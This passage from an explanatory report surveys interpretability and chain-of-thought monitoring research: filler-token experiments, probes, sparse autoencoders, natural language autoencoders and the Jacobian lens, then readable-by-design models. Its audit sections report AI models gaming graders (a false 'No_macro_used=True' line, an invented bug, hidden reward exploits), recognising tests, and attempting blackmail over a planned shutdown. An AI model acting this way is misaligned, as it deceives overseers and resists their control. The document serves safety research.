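| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on the expressions, but this number is unreliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and its provider didn't let the researchers prevent this by writing the start of the answer themselves. The researchers discarded those attempts, which probably left them with the easier problems.

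A likely reason for the real gains is that each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. Its layers can work on parts of the problem at a hundred positions at once, and attention can then collect the results. This hardly increases the opaque serial depth, because a token the researchers fixed in advance can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The gains are therefore compatible with the argument that long chains of reasoning need text.

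Other experiments give this explanation mixed support. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question added only 1.6. This fits the explanation, because the network can't work on a question before processing it. But in one test on Qwen3-235B, filler raised the score from 57.3% to 60.9%, and the score was still 60.7% when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The network can't have used those positions to work on the problem, and the researchers suspect that the filler changed how the network distributes its attention.

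The choice of filler also mattered. Random tokens helped Claude Opus 4.5 with expressions but not with multiplication. In a separate test, lists of animals reduced Qwen3.5-397B's score from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

The study makes tests that alter a chain of thought harder to interpret. If a model does worse when researchers delete its reasoning, it may have relied on the words, or it may have needed the extra positions regardless of what they contained. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would help to distinguish these possibilities. The words probably account for most of the benefit, since Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems.

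### Less of the reasoning in view

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) examines how two of a model's abilities change as developers build it. One is solving problems without a chain of thought, and the other is controlling what its chain of thought contains. The paper uses both as indirect measures of how easy the model's reasoning will be to monitor. In March, OpenAI had reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at such control, and had called this good news.

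Models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, measures how well a model predicts text. For a single token, it is 1 divided by the probability the model gave the correct token. In the earlier training example, "late" had a probability of 0.245, so the perplexity was about 4.1, as if the network were choosing among four equally likely words. After the update, it was about 1.8. Some changes to a network's design also improve reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought.

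Pre-training is designed to lower the loss, which also lowers perplexity. If the finding holds generally, the most basic way of improving a language model also reduces its need to write down its reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link and calls on all the leading companies to publish their figures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure is the same as monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. Even so, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

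Official British tests found OpenAI's recent model GPT-6 Astra more opaque than its predecessors, and the UK's AI minister said it could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, as The Stack reported. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks a deeper design may have contributed. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such changes. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

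Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitoring of three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that earlier training. These results are encouraging for predicting what a model will do, but they are weaker evidence that the text gives the model's real reasons, because a monitor can still predict the answer C from an argument for C that leaves out the professor's hint.

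## Tools for reading a network from the inside

The professor's hint that changed a model's answer must have affected its activations, even if the model's reasoning leaves the hint out. Researchers have several tools for finding such information in the activations. The simplest produces one number in answer to one question, while one of the newest produces paragraphs of English. The paragraphs are easier to read, but it is harder to tell whether everything in them came from the network.

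### Linear probes

A researcher uses a linear probe to answer one chosen question, such as whether the prompt contains someone's opinion about the answer. The researcher records a layer's activations on prompts with and without an opinion, then trains a small classifier to separate the two groups. Training produces a direction and a threshold. For each new prompt, a program takes the dot product of the activations and the direction and checks whether it passes the threshold, which takes almost no compute.

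A probe can't find a hint that nobody thought to look for. It may also detect information that the network represents but doesn't use. Suppose a probe detects the professor's opinion in a model that has just picked C. To learn whether the opinion affected the choice, the researcher would still have to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model goes back to B.

### Sparse autoencoders

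With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can look for features without naming them first. An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation, which here means a layer's whole list of numbers at one token position. It converts this into a much longer list of feature strengths, none of them negative. It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training reduces

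loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the f's are the feature strengths. The first term is the squared distance between the two activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Without the penalty, an SAE could describe the same activation in many ways. In the earlier superposition example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the point (1, 0) is feature 1 at a strength of 1. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 1 and 1 give the same point. Both descriptions rebuild the point exactly, but the first has a penalty of λ and the second 4λ, so training favours the first. Instead of using this penalty, many newer SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

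The output is a short list of active features for each token. Someone, often another language model, then has to label the features from the texts that activate them most, with the same risks as in labelling neurons. (The approach also assumes that neurons are too tangled to read directly, which Cammarata and others now dispute.)

The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. To measure how much the difference matters, researchers replace the original with the rebuilt version and check how well the network still predicts text. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran this test on GPT-4 using an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The SAE's feature labels therefore leave out information that evidently affects GPT-4's predictions.

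SAEs also did badly on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that classifiers based on SAE features did worse than a linear probe on the raw activations, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. A probe seems to be the better tool when researchers already know what they want to detect.

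A feature with a convincing label may not reflect anything the network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In automated tests, the features scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues used trained networks but fixed parts of the SAEs at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, ordinary SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. A particular feature may still be real, but researchers need to test it separately.

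### Attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features at one place in a network. Researchers use attribution graphs to connect features across layers. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study addition and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token.

The method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, first trains a replacement model, which substitutes more readable parts for the blocks of neurons. Each part predicts a block's output from a small number of active features. The replacement is a rough copy, and in an 18-layer test model it picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

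To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. Suppose a block of neurons adds 5 to a number in the residual stream, and the features account for 4 of that 5. The remaining 1 is the error term, which the researchers add back as a constant. With an error term for every layer and position, the corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The researchers also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times a fixed number, so a program can calculate all these influences and draw the strongest.

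The error terms guarantee an exact match however bad the features are, so the match is no evidence that the features are good. In the example, the graph would explain four fifths of the block's output, and the rest would be labeled "error". A graph also can't explain why an attention head drew on one word rather than another, because the attention weights are fixed. Researchers have to test a graph's explanations in the original network, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced one of the addition features.

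### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May. It uses two language models that begin as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation where it would normally receive a token's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

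loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces. The researchers compare this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was lost in the conversion to text and back.

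The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation, but the verbalizer can't, because a correction can't pass back through a choice of words. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to the original.

The loss does not require readable English, so a private code between the two models would satisfy it equally well. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The later descriptions kept the style of these summaries and may also have kept some of Opus 4.5's assumptions about how language models work. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias but did not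 study it carefully.

They tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The rabbit and the mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot that Claude 3.5 Haiku had finished with "rabbit". At the line break before the second line, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both descriptions into activations, and the researchers added a scaled version of the difference between the results to the model's residual stream at the line break. In the model's second line,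 "a starving rabbit" became "a ferocious mouse".

This worked about half the time. Some attempts produced odd endings, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations, even though the edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, but small changes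 to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

The descriptions also contain invented details. For the carrot couplet, they included the quotation "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details. More training did not make false claims less common.

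Anyone can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but there is no similar way to check a claim about the model's plans. The researchers' results don't establish that repetition is also a sign of truth for claims about plans.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the first plausible cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is some of the strongest evidence for the method, because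 the descriptions suggested a cause that the researchers could confirm independently.

In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

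The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, because a model that does may behave better than it would in normal use. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and used a grader to check whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, at least one description did so in more than 5% of transcripts, although in seven of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test. The same was true of two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. The descriptions therefore track something related to testing, but the percentages don't measure how confident the model is that it is in a test.

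Researchers altered a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku so that it exploited supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the system favoured this, and it hid the reason. An AI agent that could read the verbalizer's descriptions identified this motive without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help.

However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and so had the same hidden knowledge in its weights. It might have drawn on those weights, rather than the activation, to describe the scoring system. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for hidden motives, since the motive is real either way, but it matters more to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not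 the scoring system behind them.

The method uses about 500 tokens per activation, so it is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. It also describes what an activation contains at one point, but not how the network produced it.

### The Jacobian lens

In July, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced a method that needs less compute than the previous one. This method, the Jacobian lens, takes an activation and lists the words it makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

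A small change to an activation in one layer changes the final layer's activations at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the final layer responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t

Here t is the position of the activation and t′ is the same position or a later one. They then read an activation h with

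lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

W is the table the model uses to score tokens after its last layer, and "norm" is the usual rescaling before that step. In effect, one fixed table replaces all the remaining layers.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1, 2), and the model's last step scores "spider" by the first number and "ant" by the second. Applying that step directly would rank "ant" first. But if the layers in between swap the two numbers on average, then J, which represents their average effect, turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), and "spider" ranks first. An older method called the logit lens leaves out J. It gives similar results in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

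The researchers average over many prompts because a table from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In its middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They ran similar swaps on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

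In a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the lens listed "fight" as the model started the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When "fight" was swapped for "light", the model wrote "the morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which supports the earlier finding that a planned rhyme shapes the rest of its line.

Opus 4.5 also had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers. An inspector sees each result but not how the model got it, as with a number in a chain of thought.

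### The workspace claim

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can use. The researchers argue that language models have developed a small set of representations with a similar function. They call it the J-space and say it holds what a model can report, keep in mind on request and use flexibly in reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and they point out that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain.

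One test of this claim is whether many different processes can use the same representation. The researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. In a larger set of tests that also covered months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that don't match the words for them.

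The J-space is a small part of what a model represents. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. To test how much the J-space matters, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside that space and a part outside it, then swapped each separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item the model had "thought of" | Answering a two-step question |
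|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

In the first task, a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs; in the second, the new answer had to be the most likely one. The part of the representation inside the J-space made up only about 6–7% of the variation in the first task and 10–15% in the second, yet it had far more effect than the part outside. Swapping the outside part succeeded on 28% of two-step questions, but on only 6% when the researchers also stopped it from changing the J-space.

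Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore had some other representation of the language, which the swap did not change.

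The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They spared the words the model was about to say, to affect its internal reasoning more than its speech. Even with the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

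Suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results. If more capable models write down less of their reasoning, as studies of chains of thought suggest they will, more of it may have to pass through something like the J-space.

### How far to trust the lens

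The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and a reader has to realise that they belong together. The output is also only a list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. In the first third of the layers the lens finds almost nothing, and it isn't clear whether the model has no such content there or the lens can't read it.

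Outside researchers have reproduced several of the results. Anthropic shared an advance draft and invited a public review, and the reviewers built a lens for an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, from only 25 prompts. They thought the evidence for some kind of working memory was strong, particularly the swaps of intermediate steps. But they considered the lens a crude approximation to that memory that would miss some concepts and wrongly detect others. They found it clearly useful for suggesting explanations and less useful for confirming them.

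Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, which let the reviewers see something that English tokens might have hidden. When a line's genre was unclear, such as verse that could have been prose, the lens listed phrases meaning "what does it mean". Suppressing the directions for those phrases made the model worse at working out the context. If this preliminary result holds up, the lens can sometimes indicate what kind of processing a model is doing as well as which concepts it is using.

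### What reading adds to safety assessment

So far, these tools have been most useful for finding suspicious behaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found that the model had used a macro, a kind of shortcut, in a programming task that prohibited them, and had added a line stating "No_macro_used=True". According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model was treating this line as a way to mislead the grader, but its text contained no such reasoning. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before its text mentioned any deception.

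Researchers have also used the lens to test why a model behaved well. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

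The result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. However, removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The experiment can't fully separate this effect from a change in the model's unwritten assessment of the situation.

Training can also change what the lens finds. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Removing the same directions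 from the original model made no difference, which is good evidence that the words the lens lists can correspond to something that affects behaviour.

Showing that a model is safe is harder than finding a suspicious case. A list without "fraud" or "trick" is weak evidence of honesty, because a harmful habit might bypass the J-space, as the Spanish continuation did. The researchers say they aren't comfortable treating the lens as sufficient for monitoring.

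Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the current models' training and an assessment of their alignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

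METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

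The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues' main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable, and later assessments will depend more on evidence about what the models are disposed to do.

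## Building systems whose reasoning can be checked

Researchers use probes, autoencoders and lenses to study trained networks. Developers can also design a system so that people have less to work out after it is built. Some replace the network with a model that people can read, while others leave the network opaque and check its output.

### From a network to a decision tree

In the mid-1990s, several researchers tried to convert trained networks into rules. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a program that produces a decision tree. TREPAN runs the network on many cases, including some it generates itself, and, without reading the network's weights, builds a tree that matches the network's answers as often as possible.

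The made-up cases solve a common problem with decision trees. Every question in a tree divides the examples, so a program that learns only from data soon runs short of them. In one dataset of 303 heart patients, four yes-or-no questions that each split the patients evenly would leave about 19 per branch, which is very few for choosing a fifth question. TREPAN generates more patients who fit the branch, choosing values according to how common they are in the data, and runs the network on them. It used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

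To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN calculates

priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − share of those on which tree and network match)

Suppose 40% of cases reach one branch, where the tree matches the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches only half the time. TREPAN multiplies each branch's share of cases by its rate of disagreement with the network. This gives priorities of 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN extends the second branch first. The tree's questions can also combine conditions, such as whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms.

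Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with the original networks and with trees from C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's match with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (sites in DNA where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
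| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were also small, with about 9 to 12 questions on average. For protein-coding DNA, the C4.5 tree had 155 questions and the TREPAN tree had 10. But on promoters, the TREPAN tree and the network gave different answers about one time in seven, and in those cases the tree can't explain the network's answer.

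Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the tree works like the network. The toy complaints network labels a message a complaint exactly when it contains "late", so a tree that checks only for that word would match it on all eight combinations of words. Yet removing neuron A would stop the network from labeling "Thanks for the late delivery" a complaint, and no one could predict that from the tree alone.

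Craven and Shavlik wrote that TREPAN scales well to large networks, but the networks they tested had between 13 and 64 input features and a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. TREPAN would be hard to use on a language model for several reasons. Each input in the heart data has a fixed meaning, such as the patient's age, so a question about it is useful for every patient, whereas the seventh token of a prompt could be anything. TREPAN also makes up each input value separately, which can produce a believable patient but would produce gibberish if the inputs were words in a text. And a tree of 15 questions, the limit in the experiments, has at most 16 endpoints, while a language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

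### Starting with a readable model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people don't need opaque models for many high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans, criminal risk and health care. If a readable model is just as accurate, they can use it instead and avoid having to explain a neural network.

In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin says she came to this view while working on New York City's power grid. The data included barely legible repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. An opaque model suggested repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the grid's engineers could see what the models were doing and helped correct both the models and the data. The simple models then became much more accurate than the opaque ones.

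Rudin's general argument depends on noise. A borrower may fail to repay a loan because of an illness nobody could have predicted from the application. Such chance outcomes make it harder to tell a slightly better model from a lucky one. On a test of 1,000 cases, a model that is right 98% of the time will typically score within about 0.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, while the margin for a model that is right 80% of the time is about 1.3 points. More models therefore look equally good on noisy data, and when many models do, some of them are often simple.

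Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. The effect also limits what people can learn from explaining any one model. One model may rely heavily on a patient's age while another, equally accurate, hardly uses it, so explaining the first does not establish that age is important to the prediction.

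The pneumonia data fit Rudin's argument, since a model made of readable graphs was nearly as accurate as the networks. Craven and Shavlik's results are harder to interpret because their networks beat the ordinary trees on every task, which seems to support opaque models. On heart disease, however, TREPAN found a good readable tree that C4.5, the usual program, had missed. It was almost 11 points more accurate than C4.5's tree and had fewer questions.

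Text is noisy too, because many words could follow "The parcel arrived", but there is vastly more of it than there is data on loans or patients. On a test of a billion cases, the 1.3-point margin shrinks to about a thousandth of a point, so noise no longer hides a complex model's advantage. The columns of a medical table also have meanings before training begins, whereas a language model has to learn which combinations of tokens matter. Nobody has built a readable model that writes as well as a large network. These differences don't weaken Rudin's case about loans and patients, and her group hasn't dismissed generative systems, since one of its projects is interpretable AI-generated music.

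### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model itself more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After each update, the training program kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on.

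A connection with a weight of zero is effectively absent. An ordinary network can spread one concept across many neurons, but limiting each neuron to a few connections favors keeping a concept in one place.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they fixed parts of the network at their average activations and searched for the smallest circuit that still achieved a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network in place sharply reduced performance on its task.

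The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to draw in full. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head uses the first neuron's activation to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation from there, which makes the matching closing mark more probable.

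Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In Python, a list nested inside another list ends with two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, rather than keeping a proper count, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. To use invented numbers, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the two cases.

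This method should fail on long lists. If an inner list continues until the text has 40 tokens, its two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, and the model should write one closing bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tried this on the full model, and it made the mistake. They also got it to write two brackets after a simple list by putting extra opening brackets in a comment beforehand. Predicting a failure that nobody has seen is a demanding test of an explanation. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes when the list was longer, so explaining the sparse model helped the researchers find a weakness in models they hadn't analyzed.

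A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has thousands of times as many. Interpreting each circuit by hand also took a researcher about a day, even though the chosen tasks looked simple.

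Gao and colleagues conclude that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible. This supports the reply to Rudin, though only for one method. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. They hope to apply this to narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, without explaining everything else a model does.

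### Rules on top of a network

In a common neurosymbolic design, a neural network turns messy input, such as an image, into symbols, and explicit rules combine the symbols into a conclusion.

A standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8. For the second image, it gives 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 6. If the readings are independent, the rules multiply the probabilities for each pair:

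| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.02 |

The answer is 8, and the system can show that it came from a 3 and a 5. If the first digit was really an 8, a person can correct that symbol and the rules will produce 13. The network doesn't have to do the addition, so nobody has to search it for a hidden procedure like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, exact calculations can become impractical with more digits, because the number of possible combinations of readings grows from 100 for two digits to 10²⁰ for 20.

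This trace explains only part of the answer. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but don't explain how the network produced its symbols. A doctor who kept typing HOW to MYCIN eventually reached a fact that a person had entered, whereas a neurosymbolic trace leads back to a symbol that came from a network. The reason the network read a particular scribble as a 3 is somewhere in its weights.

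The symbol may not mean what its name suggests. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its training checks only whether the car stops, the network can learn to report a pedestrian as a red light, because the rules still produce the right action. The car would stop for the pedestrian, but the trace would read "red light, therefore stop". If engineers then reused the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the vehicle could drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

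They also describe a version of the digit exercise in which the network sees three images and training requires only that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can always satisfy this correct rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, but the symbols it produces are then useless for identifying the digits.

Developers can reduce this problem by training the network directly on images labeled with symbols such as "pedestrian". People then have to choose the symbols and usually label many examples. Adding more rules also helps because fewer wrong readings satisfy all of them, but some may remain.

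Safety rules have the same problem. A "shield" is a program that checks each action a system proposes and blocks any that break a written requirement. A shield is stronger than a penalty for bad actions during training, because a penalised system can still trade safety for something else. But a shield that blocks driving towards pedestrians works only for the pedestrians the network detects.

### A proof from a network, a check from a program

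A symbolic program can also check a complete solution that a network has written. In mathematics, the solution is a proof that contains everything needed to check it, so the checker doesn't depend on the network's interpretation of the world.

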